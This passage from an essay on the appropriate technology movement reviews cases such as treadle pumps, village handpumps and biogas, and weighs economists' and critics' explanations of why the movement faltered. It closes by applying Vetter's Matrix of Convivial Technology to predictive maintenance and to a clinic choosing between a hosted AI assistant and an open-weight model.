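| Shah and colleagues | Review of studies and a survey of six areas | $50–500 a year, most often near $100 |

One pump can water at most about 0.28 hectares, so the Bangladesh figures come to between $34 and $123 per crop. Shah and colleagues call $100 a conservative average. The Nepal figures suggest that the typical household gained somewhat less and that a successful minority pulled the average up.

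None of this evidence is as strong as the Orissa trial. IDE supported the study by Shah and colleagues, who say they did not design it to measure income. Gunnar Barnes, who invented the pump, co-wrote the 1991 study. Buyers tended to own more land than farmers without pumps and were probably more enterprising, so some of them would have prospered anyway. But even a gain of $35 would have covered the price of a cheap pump within a year, and farmers in Bangladesh kept buying the pumps for years.

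Shah and colleagues describe one of the most successful treadle pump users, a Bangladeshi farmer who grew aubergines on an eighth of a hectare. He and another man took turns to pedal for 10 to 12 hours a day over six or seven months. He could expect to clear about $1,250 for some 400 days of mostly family labour, or roughly $3 a day. Less enterprising users generally earned between 1.5 and 2.5 times the local wage for their extra work. A pump that needed no pedalling would have been easier on them, and some better-off users moved on to diesel pumps or bought water instead. In one Bangladeshi village, the poorest farmers took up treadle pumps several years after their neighbours and kept them.

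Competition helped spread the pump in Bangladesh, where 84 manufacturers sold it at many levels of quality and some 2,400 mechanics installed and repaired it. More than half of the pumps sold there in 1993 cost $3 or less. When IDE insisted on its own high standard, demand for pumps from its affiliated manufacturers fell by more than 40% between 1988 and 1990, while their competitors' sales rose sharply. Demand recovered after IDE began to offer three grades. In India, IDE kept tight control of design, quality and price. Shah and colleagues thought this was one reason for slow sales there, along with subsidies for diesel pumps.

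### Village handpumps

The India Mark II handpump came from the opposite approach. In the early 1970s many Indian villages drew water with cast-iron pumps designed for a single household. These broke quickly when a whole village used them, and surveys in the middle of the decade found about three-quarters out of order. UNICEF worked with Indian engineers and a state-owned company to develop the Mark II, a much stronger steel pump. Factories began producing it in quantity in the late 1970s to a national standard, and inspectors checked their work, so parts from one maker fitted another's pumps. Manufacturers have since made millions, and it became the most widely used handpump in the world.

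The Mark II was cheap per person served, but villagers could neither make it nor fully maintain it. Replacing a worn seal at the bottom of a deep well meant lifting out a long string of heavy pipes, which usually took a government crew and special tools. This conflicted with the policy of village-level operation and maintenance that the World Bank and the United Nations Development Programme promoted in the 1980s. Both organizations wanted pumps that a village caretaker could repair with simple tools and that factories in the same country could make. Engineers responded with a successor, the Mark III, whose working parts villagers could pull up without lifting the pipes.

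Zimbabwe's Bush Pump came closer to that ideal. An engineer there designed the first version in 1933, and later engineers simplified and strengthened it. Its lever pivots on a block of hardwood, and villagers can do many of the repairs with a few spanners. Zimbabwean companies make it, and the government adopted it as the national standard.

*Functionality of handpump water supplies* (Foster, Furey and colleagues, 2019) reports how many handpumps worked in 47 countries. In six of Zimbabwe's eight provinces, 28% of nearly 30,000 handpumps were out of order between 2014 and 2017. The figures do not separate models, but most of these were probably Bush Pumps, which were designed for village repair. Zimbabwe's rate was no better than the average for sub-Saharan Africa, where the paper estimates that 175,000 of 680,000 handpumps, or 26%, were not working in 2015. Zimbabwe's long economic crisis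 may account for some of the breakdowns.

Officially, only 6% of India's 5.7 million public pumps were out of order, but this figure is probably too low. The ministry had reported 11.8% in 2009. In the state of Bihar, a 2012 assessment found 19.5% out of order, while the official system recorded 1.9%. India's advantage over Africa may also have little to do with pump design, because a dense population makes it easier for mechanics and parts dealers to stay in business.

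Pumps of different ages will never all work on the same day, so these figures need a realistic benchmark. Carter and Ross (2016), in *Beyond ‘functionality’ of handpump-supplied rural water services in developing countries*, used a simple model to show that no more than about 85% would normally be working. By that standard, about 102,000 of the 175,000 broken pumps were to be expected, and some 73,000 had failed because of something worse than ordinary wear. But a pump counted as working may still give little water or dirty water.

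Many water points fail early. Global Water Challenge and RWSN (2016) published data from 11 countries in which almost 15% of water points of all kinds had failed after one year and 25% by the fourth year. Early results were better in programmes run by ten charities, where 92% of water points less than a year old were working (Murray, *Rural Water Point Functionality*). Failures this early suggest bad wells or poor installation as well as wear.

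More complex water systems would not necessarily have lasted longer than handpumps. *What's Working, Where, and for How Long* (Banks and Furey, 2016) found that other types of water point worked about as often as handpumps. Piped systems need power, fuel or skilled staff, and someone still has to pay for repairs.

Who owns and maintains a pump seems to matter a good deal. In the Cambodian data, 20% of communal handpumps were out of order, compared with 5% of private ones. Private owners may have had newer pumps or more money, but they also knew who was responsible for repairs. In Guinea, 18% of pumps were out of order, a result observers credit to a strict policy of using standard models. The rates were lower in Burkina Faso (11%) and Benin (12%), which had both tried new ways of managing repairs.

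Village-level maintenance thus needed outside support. *Handpumps Bring Water to Rural African Communities, but Many Are Broken* (allAfrica, March 2026) describes a study by operations researchers of 3,584 pumps maintained by charities in Ethiopia, Malawi and the Central African Republic. Their model suggests that regular servicing would cost the charities no more than waiting for breakdowns, and could cut the time pumps are out of use by as much as 60% in some places. In Malawi, villagers trained by the charity do the basic upkeep, and the charity's staff handle breakdowns. The researchers estimate that 100,000 or more pumps are broken in sub-Saharan Africa, out of a total of between 500,000 and 1.3 million. The range for the total is too wide to show whether things have improved since 2015.

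### Biogas in China and India

China spread household biogas faster than it could train builders. Villagers and local teams built about seven million digesters in the 1970s, many of them hastily and with poor materials, and more than half were out of use by the early 1980s. The government then issued standard designs and trained technicians, and from 2003 it also paid large subsidies. By the early 2010s China had about 40 million household digesters. Many of these fell idle too, but often because families had moved to cities, stopped keeping pigs or switched to electricity and bottled gas.

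India began its national biogas programme in 1981 and had helped to build nearly five million family digesters by the mid-2010s. A brick-domed design from 1984 was cheaper because it did not need a steel gas holder, which also tended to rust. But even a small digester needs the dung of several cattle, which the poorest families do not have. Local surveys have found between about half and nearly all of the digesters in use, with the highest rates where owners could call on a nearby builder for repairs.

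### What the cases have in common

The table compares the cases on the criteria of price, local making and upkeep, and on whether users chose the purpose.

| Technology | Criteria it met | Criteria it missed | Take-up | Whether use lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled toolcarrier | Far cheaper than a tractor; no fuel | Price beside ordinary tools; ease of use | About 10,000 made | Hardly ever, except as a cart |
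| Orissa stove | Low price; local materials; household upkeep | Purpose came mainly from the charity | Over 70% of first lottery winners | Partly; use fell in year three and rose after repairs |
| Treadle pump | Low price; local making and repair; users' own purpose | Little, apart from the hard labour | Over 1 million sold in Bangladesh, about 200,000 in eastern India and Nepal | Largely; 700,000–800,000 in use around 2000 |
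| India Mark II | Low price per person; users' own purpose | Village making; full village upkeep | Millions | Largely; India's figures for all handpumps out of order run from 6% to nearly 20% |
| Zimbabwe Bush Pump | National manufacture; much village upkeep; users' own purpose | Outside money and parts still needed | Most of Zimbabwe's village pumps | Mostly; about 28% out of order |
| Biogas in China | Local materials; household ownership | Skilled building, at first | About 7 million, later 40 million | Over half of the first wave failed; many later ones fell idle |
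| Biogas in India | Household ownership; local fuel | Affordable only with cattle | Nearly 5 million | Varied widely by district |

Neither low price nor local manufacture explains which projects succeeded. The Orissa stove cost its users less than a treadle pump but did worse. The India Mark II depended on factories and inspectors, while the treadle pump spread through small workshops that ignored IDE's standard. The consequences of poor manufacture may explain the difference. A farmer who buys a poor treadle pump for $3 can replace it the next season, but a village with a broken deep-well pump may have no other safe water, so standard parts and inspection matter more for the deep-well pump.

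Most of the technologies that lasted gave users something they already wanted, soon enough for them to notice. A farmer could see a crop growing in the dry season, and a villager could see water coming out of a spout. These technologies also tended to have someone with a reason to keep them working, such as a paid mechanic, a government crew or a private owner. Even equipment designed for easy repair needs such a person, though the design makes their work easier.

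This pattern is only a plausible reading of seven cases. Researchers studied them because they were large, famous or disappointing, so they are not a fair sample of what the movement produced. Depending on the row, "lasting" refers to pumps that give water on the day of a visit, meals cooked in the past week, or machines that farmers have not yet thrown away. Only the stove study used a lottery to separate the effect of the equipment from the effect of who chose to use it, and it did not test whether paid repairs or a different purpose would have kept the stoves in use.

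These few cases are enough to refute the common assumption that equipment will achieve its purpose if it is cheap, locally made, simple to maintain, effective in a laboratory and liked by its users. The Orissa researchers noticed the failure only because they continued their study past the first year. If they had stopped then, they would have wrongly credited the stove with several more years of cleaner air.

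## Why the movement largely failed

The Orissa researchers could say exactly what their stove had failed to do. People who call the whole movement a failure are usually less precise and may mean any of three things.

Few of the movement's designs reached many people. In *The Death of Appropriate Technology I*, Polak (2010) knew of only a handful of tools that had reached more than 10,000 people who needed them. The treadle pump, the India Mark II hand pump and household biogas were exceptions.

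Donors and governments withdrew their support. The appropriate technology organisations GATE in Germany and TOOL in the Netherlands closed, and Congress stopped funding Appropriate Technology International in Washington. In *AT then and now*, the economist Frances Stewart (2022) adds that the governments of poor countries had never much liked the idea, and that the debt crisis of the 1980s turned attention elsewhere.

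Large systems also continued to develop as before. Britain responded to the 1973 oil shock mainly by speeding up North Sea oil and gas development and expanding its nuclear programme.

Farmers' refusal of toolcarriers has little to do with governments' choice of power stations, so the movement's failure does not need a single explanation.

### Tools without a price

Polak, whose organisation IDE promoted the treadle pump, thinks the movement died because "well-intentioned tinkerers" led it and hardly anyone designed for a market. On a plane in about 1990, he met a young engineer who was designing a toolcarrier for African farmers. When Polak asked what it would cost, the engineer had no idea. Polak decided at once that the project was doomed, because he thinks a designer has to start from a price that poor customers will pay.

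The toolcarrier and the treadle pump fit this explanation. The Orissa stove does not, since it cost a household about 75 cents and still fell into disrepair. The India Mark II and China's digesters don't fit it either, since they spread by the million with heavy support from governments and aid agencies.

Polak's subtitle is "If You Can't Sell it Don't Do it". A trial in Kenya gives a reason to doubt this as a general rule. The economists Jessica Cohen and Pascaline Dupas offered pregnant women mosquito nets at different prices. Raising the price from zero to 60 US cents cut the share of women who took a net by 60 percentage points, and women who paid were no more likely to use their nets than women who got them free. Polak's advice is good for a pump that earns its owner money within a season, but worse for a product whose benefits come slowly or go partly to other people, because many people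 who need such a product will not buy it.

### Whether labour-intensive methods wasted capital

Several economists thought the movement's methods would leave poor countries worse off even at a low price. In the 1950s Richard Eckaus argued that there was generally only one efficient technique for making a well-defined industrial product. According to United Nations University's *Technology and employment*, he expected this technique to need a lot of capital and to come from an industrial country. If he was right, the labour-intensive alternatives used more workers and no less capital for the same output, so they would not have been worth choosing at any wage.

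Amartya Sen showed in *Choice of Techniques* (1960) that even an efficient labour-intensive method could be the wrong choice for a country short of savings. Suppose that £1 million buys the equipment for either method in the table, and that every worker earns and spends £100 a year. The figures are invented.

| Method | Workers | Output per worker | Total output | Left after wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
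| Labour-intensive | 1,000 | £120 | £120,000 | £20,000 |
| Capital-intensive | 200 | £400 | £80,000 | £60,000 |

At first, the labour-intensive method produces more and employs five times as many people. But if the owners reinvest everything left after wages in more of the same equipment, the labour-intensive method grows by 2% a year and the capital-intensive one by 6%. The capital-intensive method then overtakes the labour-intensive one in output after about 11 years and in employment after about 42. Whether the capital-intensive method is the better choice depends on how long people can wait for work, whether the owners do reinvest, and whether the government could raise the savings in some other way, such as through taxes.

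Arghiri Emmanuel went further in the early 1980s. He argued that technology designed for poor countries would be underdeveloped technology, and that these countries should get the most advanced methods they could, including from multinational companies. Many delegates who heard Schumacher's ideas in Cambridge in 1964 had felt the same.

Kaplinsky, an economist, recalls that when he began his career in the early 1970s, poor countries seemed to have a choice between inefficient technologies and highly inappropriate imported ones. He calls this an untested assertion, and he tested it on sugar in a chapter of Stewart's 1987 collection *Macro-Policies for Appropriate Technology in Developing Countries*. Large mills boil cane juice under reduced pressure in vacuum pans, while much smaller plants boil it in open pans. Engineers had recently improved the smaller plants' equipment.

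The table compares the two methods for the same national output of sugar. Output per unit of capital and per worker is set at 100 for the vacuum-pan mills in each country. The cost per ton assumes that every plant is new.

| Country and method | Plants needed | Output per unit of capital | Output per worker | Cost per ton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, vacuum pan | 327 | 100 | 100 | £238 |
| India, improved open pan | 2,682 | 141 | 34 | £201 |
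| Kenya, vacuum pan | 2.6 | 100 | 100 | £287 |
| Kenya, improved open pan | 81 | 369 | 17 | £190 |

The open-pan plants needed three to six times as many workers, but they used less capital and made cheaper sugar, so Eckaus's argument fails for sugar. Their cost advantage nearly disappears, however, when they are compared with old mills. Official prices, which reflected what existing mills had originally paid for their equipment, were £196 a ton in India and £193 in Kenya.

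Some of the saving also came at the workers' expense. Indian open-pan plants generally ran two twelve-hour shifts with no regular day off, while the vacuum-pan mills ran three shifts and a six-day week. With decent hours, the open-pan plants would have employed even more people, and their sugar would have cost more. Indian consumers thought open-pan sugar was inferior, so it sold at a discount. This supports the complaint about second-rate products, although the discount also let poorer people afford the sugar.

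Case studies of other industries in the 1970s and 1980s also found a wide choice of techniques, according to United Nations University. The range was widest for simple consumer goods and narrower for products that needed precision. The studies were small and very mixed, so they don't establish whether this holds for industry in general.

Stewart concedes part of Eckaus's argument. As knowledge advances, older labour-intensive methods fall behind newer ones in output per unit of capital as well as per worker, and manufacturers in rich countries stop making the machines. A poor country therefore could not simply buy an intermediate technology ready-made. Somebody had to develop it first, as engineers did with the open-pan process.

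### Stewart's reply

Stewart blames government policy for how few firms used labour-intensive methods that may have been efficient. A firm chooses its equipment according to its goals, the prices and credit available to it, its customers and the methods it knows about. Appropriate technology groups ran single projects, such as wool spinning in Nepal, and did not try to change these conditions.

Her contributors found many policies that favoured large machines. Kenya gave vacuum-pan sugar mills a generous tax allowance for depreciation. In the Philippines, the government and the World Bank subsidised loans for tractors, which displaced farm workers and added little to output. Many donors paid only for imported equipment, so a project that spent its money on local wages was harder to finance.

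Jeffrey James's chapter on state-owned firms in Kenya and Tanzania is the best evidence for this argument. Kenya was openly capitalist and Tanzania socialist, yet firms in both countries tended to choose large, capital-intensive plants that made sophisticated products. James's explanation is that managers advanced by starting as many projects as possible, and the quickest way to do so was to accept foreign finance. That finance usually came with a foreign supplier's technology, so the managers hardly chose a technique at all.

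In Taiwan and South Korea in the 1960s, wages and interest rates more closely reflected the real scarcity of labour and capital, and local firms adapted imported machines to use less capital per worker. Latin American firms in the 1970s, which faced different prices and aimed at wealthier customers, more often adapted them to use more capital per worker.

Correcting distorted prices for labour and capital would probably not have been enough. United Nations University concludes from the case studies that these distortions mattered less than many other influences, such as the cost of raw materials, weak competition and a shortage of supervisors. East Asia's success also drew governments away from the movement. Its export factories created so many jobs that economists and planners took them as the model for employment and lost interest in choosing techniques village by village.

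### Better mousetraps

In *The Whale and the Reactor*, the political theorist Langdon Winner traces the American movement partly to disappointment with politics. After 1969, with protest marches ending in shootings and trials, many activists turned to solar collectors, windmills and roof gardens. They expected to change society by building better technology that others would choose to adopt. If enough people copied a neighbour's solar house, they believed, the country would not need nuclear power stations.

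Winner thinks it was naive to hope that people would adopt better technology simply because it was better. The activists did not ask who controlled energy and farming, or how those people would respond to a threat. They also paid little attention to history, so they seldom knew why earlier alternatives had lost. Their devices were often no better than existing ones. Visitors to demonstration sites often heard that the windmill was under repair and that the solar collector would be working next week.

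Schumacher gave Winner's argument some support. Willoughby (1990), in *A Review of Plausible Criticisms*, quotes him as saying, "I have no hope in politicians." Schumacher thought a new government would behave much like the old one as long as the technology stayed the same.

Many people in the movement thought about power. Greene (1978), in *The Near Side of Utopia*, reports a discussion in Washington at which the journalist David Dickson said that the fundamental question was who would control technology. Colin Norman of the Worldwatch Institute expected many of the new devices to fail unless land ownership and the credit system also changed. The movement had this analysis but lacked an organisation that could act on it.

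Winner dates the movement's death "almost to the hour and minute" to the evening of 4 November 1980, when it became clear that Ronald Reagan had won the presidential election. The New Atlantis calls this ludicrous, arguing that a movement an election can kill was never alive, and that interest in appropriate technology continued without presidential support.

Winner says that a new president should not have been enough to finish the movement, but that its members had depended on sympathetic officials more than they realised. Decker's history of the American movement, *Tilters with Windmills* (1988), describes cuts that fit this account. The new administration abolished the agency that paid for the National Center for Appropriate Technology, ended a pilot research programme and sharply reduced the Energy Department's small grants. California's next governor closed the state's Office of Appropriate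 Technology.

Decker also describes trouble before the election. Factions fought during the national centre's first year, and by the end of it the director had been dismissed and staff loyal to him had left. Two of the most promising community projects in New York collapsed at the end of the 1970s, partly because government agencies pressed them to do too much too fast. So 1980 is a fair date for the end of federal patronage in the United States, but a poor one for the end of the movement elsewhere, which Polak thinks lasted until about 2000.

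### What institutions took and what they left

In Britain a state monopoly ran the electricity supply and preferred large coal and nuclear stations, so inventors of small windmills had almost no way to enter the industry. When the government funded wind power research in the 1970s, most of the money went to established firms and institutes, which worked on giant turbines for the national grid. Officials judged these turbines by whether they could match the price of electricity from coal. The activists, by contrast, had begun by asking how people could adapt their homes and habits to the energy that sun and wind supplied.

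The activists could not agree on allies. Some worked with trade unionists at Lucas Aerospace, who proposed to save their jobs by making heat pumps, fuel cells and wind turbines. Others distrusted mass production and wanted small communities to make their own equipment. The company's managers resisted the plan, and after 1979 Margaret Thatcher's government reduced the power of the unions and the local councils that had shown an interest.

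British institutions took up individual techniques. In Durham, the local Friends of the Earth group used job-creation grants to train unemployed people to insulate pensioners' homes, and the government later turned such schemes into a national programme. The early organic farmers had wanted small mixed farms that sold to people nearby, but the supermarkets that took up organic food wanted large quantities all year round, in standard sizes and without blemishes. By the early 2000s, supermarkets imported about 70% of their organic food, often over great distances, and bought from large specialist growers.

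American retailers had done something similar. In 1977 the Neiman-Marcus Christmas catalogue offered "His and Her Urban Windmills" for $16,000 each, and suggested using the power for hair rollers and a sun lamp.

Some good came of this. The pensioners had warmer homes, and the organic growers used fewer chemicals no matter where they sold their crops. But supermarket shoppers had no more say over farming than before, and giving them that say had been the purpose for many activists.

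The movement did better in Denmark, where institutions were more open, which is consistent with the view that closed institutions held it back in Britain. Denmark had a tradition of local cooperatives, rural colleges that valued practical skills, and small firms that already made farm machinery. Opposition to nuclear power led the government to provide test facilities, access to the grid and subsidies for cooperatives that bought wind turbines. By the early 2000s Danish companies had about half of the world market. But as the industry grew from village workshops into large exporters, some of the movement's social aims faded.

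### "Fits its context" and "small and simple"

Witold Rybczynski, who had worked on appropriate technology for poor countries, said in 1978 that the movement was "not a failure" but "just too much of a success". Decker quotes him as saying that high-technology companies could now make appropriate devices in addition to everything else they made. The editors of *RAIN*, one of the movement's magazines, had already wondered after Schumacher's death whether to let the term "appropriate technology" die with him, because it was turning into "an empty slogan".

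Willoughby traces much of the confusion to two definitions. Under the general-principles definition, a technology is appropriate if people have tailored it "to fit the psychosocial and biophysical context" of a particular place and time. That context includes people's aims and institutions as well as the climate and materials. Under the specific-characteristics definition, a technology is appropriate if it has certain features, such as low cost, small size or simplicity. Willoughby would allow a list of such features only after someone has studied a place to learn which ones matter there. Advocates often applied the same list everywhere, so they could recommend small biogas digesters to villages that needed large ones.

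The criteria on a list can also conflict. Robin Clarke, a British advocate, drew up 35 criteria for "soft technology" and insisted that they formed a coherent whole, but Winner replies that many of them conflict. For example, wood-burning stoves are decentralised but have badly polluted the air in some towns, and some of history's worst sweatshops were labour-intensive.

Stewart nevertheless prefers a list of features to the economist's definition, by which the appropriate technology is whichever one maximises social welfare. That technology is the right choice by definition, but an engineer still has no idea what to look for. A government that wanted prestige projects could also define welfare to suit itself and call a steelworks appropriate. Stewart therefore keeps the list and adds a separate check that the technology is efficient. Willoughby's definition also needs specific criteria,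 since a buyer learns little from "fits its context" until somebody writes down what fitting would mean in that place.

Vagueness probably helped the movement to grow. At the Washington discussion that Greene attended, Decker called it a "double-edged sword" that attracted broad support but would cause real tension once people got down to specifics. The quarrels at the national centre support his view. But vagueness alone does not usually end a movement. "Sustainable development" is at least as vague, and governments and companies have used the phrase for decades. The greater harm was practical, because a funder who could not tell whether a project met the standard could not use it to protect good projects or stop bad ones.

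### What outlived the movement

Some of the technologies the movement championed have done very well. Wind and solar power together supplied about 15% of the world's electricity in 2024. Organic farms cover about 2% of the world's farmland, and ordinary supermarkets sell their produce. Schumacher's organisation survives as Practical Action.

The movement helped start Denmark's wind industry but did much less for solar cells, which Bell Labs developed in the 1950s and which found their first important market in satellites. Solar power became cheap after governments guaranteed a market for it and Chinese factories expanded to supply it. One of the most important guarantees was a German law passed in 2000 by a coalition that included the Green party. Winner had written in the 1980s that Europe's Greens were making the strongest continuing effort to turn the movement's ideals into a programme.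 Solar panels, the activists' favourite device, thus succeeded through parliamentary politics and mass production, and villages can run them without being able to make them.

Illich's ideas directly influenced early personal computing. Lee Felsenstein, an engineer in Berkeley, California, helped run Community Memory, a public message board used from a terminal in a record shop. In the mid-1970s he read *Tools for Conviviality* and designed a computer terminal that its users could understand, repair and extend. He chaired the meetings of the Homebrew Computer Club, where hobbyists swapped designs and Steve Wozniak showed the first Apple computer. Felsenstein later designed the Osborne 1, one of the first portable computers to sell widely. Much of the industry afterwards moved to sealed machines that few owners can repair, so in computing too, the technology spread more widely than the idea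 that users should be able to understand, repair and extend it.

Winner thinks the movement's real legacy is its influence on ideas. Engineers and planners now take sustainability and human scale into account more often, and fewer of them treat efficiency as a purely technical matter. That is a considerable achievement, though it is hard to measure and other environmentalists share the credit.

### Which explanations can be true together

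Most of the explanations cover different cases. Polak's works well for farmers who rejected a tool because it cost too much. Stewart's fits firms and public agencies, whose choices depended on credit, aid and tax. Winner's argument and the British evidence apply mainly to networks such as electricity, which a household could not change by buying a better product. Willoughby's distinction helps explain why absorption was so easy, since activists who had defined their cause as small windmills had little ground to object when a department store sold one.

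Eckaus and Stewart disagree about whether efficient labour-intensive methods existed. Such methods did exist for sugar, and probably for many simple goods. For other products, somebody has to check each case.

Polak and Winner also disagree, although both criticise the same tinkerers. Polak's remedy is to design better products and sell them, while Winner doubts that better products succeed on their own. The treadle pump supports Polak, since farmers could buy one without anyone's permission. Wind and solar power support Winner, because they needed access to the grid and a guaranteed market before they could compete. Which of them is right seems to depend on whether a user can adopt the technology alone.

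Sen's argument is compatible with nearly all the others, but it changes what counts as success. A project that employs many people today may still leave a country with less to invest, and the movement seldom measured this effect.

Each explanation implies a condition for any new set of criteria:

- Polak would require a designer to know, before starting, what the intended users will pay.
- Eckaus and Sen would require proof that the favoured option does not use more of everything for the same result, and a count of what it leaves to invest.
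- Emmanuel would require that nobody use the criteria to keep poor people from the best tools available.
- Stewart would require the people who set prices, grants and purchasing rules to apply the criteria too.
- Winner would require the criteria to name who can enforce them against those who would lose by them.
- The British experience suggests writing the social aim into the requirement itself, so that an organisation cannot comply by adopting the technique alone.
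- Rybczynski and Willoughby would require a test of fit for a named place and purpose, with size and simplicity counted only where they matter there.

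## Scoring technologies with the Matrix of Convivial Technology

Willoughby wanted fieldwork to come before any list of desirable features. The German ethnographer Andrea Vetter came close to following that order in *The Matrix of Convivial Technology* (2018). She spent several years with groups that build their own equipment, then arranged the values she found in a grid of 20 cells. Her grid is the most developed attempt to turn the movement's criteria into a tool for assessing technologies.

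### How Vetter built the grid

The fieldwork ran from 2011 to 2017, much of it in Berlin. Vetter interviewed designers, joined workshops and watched a group called Open Source Ecology Berlin build a cargo bike in a school's bicycle workshop. The groups leaned towards degrowth, the view that societies must give up economic growth to stay within environmental limits. Her book on the research, *Konviviale Technik* (2023), concentrates on two of their technologies, the cargo bike and the composting toilet. The bike's designers publish the plans so that anyone can copy or change them. She studied the toilet at a seminar centre, a festival site and a climate protest camp.

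Vetter collected the values that came up in interviews and building sessions, added others from earlier writing on alternative technology, including Illich's, and merged terms that meant nearly the same thing. She first drew the result as a flower, then as a compass, and finally as a grid with five dimensions. For each one, she gives a main question and acknowledges a dispute she could not settle.

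| Dimension | Main question | A pair of opposed terms | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | What does it bring about between people? | Promotes competition / promotes cooperation | How to weigh one stage of a product's life against another |
| Access | Who can make or use it, where and how? | Secret or patented / open knowledge | Whether amateurs should be able to build it, or only skilled people |
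| Adaptability | How independent is it, and how easily does it link to other things? | Rigid / changeable | Which parts to standardise |
| Bio-interaction | How does it affect living organisms? | Toxic waste / ecological cycles | Which ecological cycles to favour |
| Appropriateness | How does what goes in compare with what comes out, given the context? | Planned obsolescence / durable | At which stage it matters most |

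Bio-interaction requires a convivial technology to benefit living things as well as keep pollution low. A composting toilet, for example, returns nutrients to the soil. Vetter's example of appropriateness is a hand-pushed onion planter that a farmer designed and published. It is ten times as fast as planting by hand and costs a few hundred euros, far less than a tractor attachment for the same job.

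Each dimension applies at four levels. Material covers extracting, processing and disposing of raw materials, and production covers putting the parts together. Use covers doing the task the technology was made for, and infrastructure covers the surroundings it needs, such as wide paths and parking spaces for a cargo bike. Vetter started from the stages of a standard environmental life-cycle assessment (extraction, production, use and disposal). When she tried them out, she found that infrastructure was missing, so she added it and moved disposal into the material level.

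Each cell of the matrix combines one dimension with one level, and in the most widely usable version it contains several pairs of opposed terms. For access at the level of use, the pairs include expensive or cheap, hard or easy to learn, owned by an investor or by the users, and repairable only by experts or by anyone handy. A group that has built a cargo bike, for example, discusses where the bike falls on each pair. The bike may do well on some pairs and badly on others. Sharing it can bring neighbours together, although its metal comes from mines with poor working conditions. This kind of conflict came up at many of Vetter's workshops.

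The matrix also has a blank version for groups that want to supply their own terms, and one that puts each pair of terms at the ends of a scale from −3 to +3. Vetter no longer recommends the scale. Some people found it easier to fill in, but groups ended up arguing about whether something was a 2 or a −2, and the numbers gave a false impression of precision.

### Meyers's test on machine learning

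Meyers (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in a degrowth context*, made the first systematic attempt to apply the matrix to a digital technology. She chose predictive maintenance, in which sensors continuously monitor factory machines and a machine-learning program estimates when one will need repair. Its supporters say it prevents leaks, makes machines last longer and catches faults before a machine produces defective goods. If any kind of AI suits a degrowth society, predictive maintenance looks like a promising candidate.

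The grid was designed for physical objects, so Meyers had to decide what the "material" of a program is. She chose the raw materials in the sensors and servers, and treated the manufacture of those devices as production. Use covered everything from collecting data and training the program to issuing repair alerts. Infrastructure covered the monitored factory machines and the data storage and computing power that the program relies on.

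Meyers read appropriateness as a reminder to fit the rest of the analysis to a particular context, so she chose a particular application and did not assess appropriateness separately. She found three broad limits in the remaining 16 cells.

The first limit is complexity. Only a handful of companies can make the chips, and the machines they use are very expensive and hard to run. Few people have the training to understand the programs, and even specialists cannot easily follow how some models reach a result. Factory workers therefore cannot change or repair the system, and the firm often has to hire consultants.

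The second is environmental harm. Electronics require mining and produce waste that people rarely recycle, and servers use a lot of energy. Meyers gives predictive maintenance a lower score because it contributes nothing useful to the ecosystem, even if it reduces a factory's pollution.

The third is the size of the infrastructure. Constant monitoring produces more data than most local organisations can store and process, so they turn to cloud services, which a few multinational companies dominate. These organisations then lose control of their data and cannot run the system from their own premises.

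Meyers makes four proposals in response:

- Open-source programs, learning among peers, and a preference for models that people can explain.
- Recycled electronics and programs designed to use little energy.
- Community-run computing in place of private cloud services.
- Democratic discussion in the workplace about whether and how to use machine learning.

The last of these is the easiest for a single employer to adopt. The third would need the kind of outside support that kept village handpumps working, because somebody has to pay for community servers and repair them.

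Her results depend a good deal on how she filled in the cells. One of the bio-interaction pairs contrasts polluting water with improving its quality. A program that warns of a failing pipe could keep chemicals out of a river, so another assessor might have given it credit here. Meyers mentions this benefit when she introduces the technology, but her results table lists only its conflicts with conviviality. The study is therefore useful for identifying problems but gives little guidance on whether a factory would be better off without the system.

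### Two AI systems in three cells

Suppose a clinic wants AI to draft letters to patients. It could pay for a frontier assistant such as Claude Fable 5.2, which runs on the supplier's servers, or run an open-weight model on a server in its own building. The table fills in three cells of the grid for each option, using opposed terms from Meyers's version and her definitions of the levels.

| Cell | Opposed terms | Hosted frontier assistant | Open-weight model on the clinic's server |
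|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptability, infrastructure | Operable only from a distance / locally operable | Distance | Local |
| | Centralised / distributed | Centralised | Distributed |
| | Repairable by experts / by skilled people | Only the supplier's staff | A technician can mend the server and restore the model, but not correct the model's faults |
| Access, production | Elitist / open to anyone | Elitist | Elitist |
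| | Cost-intensive / low-cost | Cost-intensive | Cost-intensive |
| | Secret or patented / freely accessible knowledge | Mostly secret or patented | Mostly secret or patented |
| Relatedness, use | Preconfigured only / allows creativity | Allows creativity | Allows creativity, and the clinic can also modify the model |
| | Alienating from one's body / useful extension of it | Hard to apply | Hard to apply |
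| | Controlled by others / self-determined | The supplier can change or withdraw the model | The clinic controls its copy; staff and patients may not |

The two differ clearly in the first cell. Reichel's *Artificial Intelligence as Convivial Technology*, which also uses Vetter's grid, describes an ideal AI application that runs on a single long-lasting device that uses little energy and seldom needs the internet. An open-weight model on the premises partly meets this ideal.

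The two models score the same in the second cell because both run on chips from the same few factories. This is partly because Meyers's definitions place training, the step that fewest organisations can afford, under use. If an assessor moved training to production, the open-weight model would score slightly better on secrecy, since anyone can download its parameters, although developers often keep the training data secret.

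The answer in the third cell depends on whose self-determination the assessor considers. The clinic gains control by owning the server, but a receptionist whose manager requires her to use the model does not, nor does a patient who receives a confusing letter. The pair of terms about the body suits a cargo bike, which extends the rider's own strength, but makes little sense for a program that writes letters. Vetter has found this problem with other technologies, and suggests either separate versions of the matrix for fields such as energy, building and transport, or a return to the blank grid.

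None of the three cells records which model writes better letters.

### Whether the grid measures anything

To work as a measuring device, Vetter's matrix needs a rule for combining scores, and it has none. If the clinic went back to her old scale, it might give the hosted assistant −3 on adaptability of infrastructure and its own server +2. On energy, it might give the hosted assistant −1 and its own server −3, because its server would sit idle all night while the supplier's machines stayed busy. With equal weights, the clinic's own server wins, −1 to −4. If energy counts three times as much, the hosted assistant wins, −6 to −7. Both weightings are reasonable, and Vetter lists how to weigh the levels among the questions she has not answered.

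The matrix also sets no threshold for how many bad cells are too many. Averaging all 20 cells would not help much, because a five-point gap in one cell changes the average by only a quarter of a point, and most of the other cells would be nearly the same for any two digital products.

Neither Vetter nor Meyers tested whether different people fill in the grid the same way. Meyers was the only assessor in her study. Several of Vetter's groups assessed equipment they had built or ran themselves, including the festival and the protest camp, which judged their own toilets. Researchers could easily test agreement by giving ten people the same facts about one product, having them fill in the grid separately, and counting how often they agree. People's ratings agreed only modestly in the HumanAgencyBench check, and agreement on the grid might well be lower because Vetter's terms are broader.

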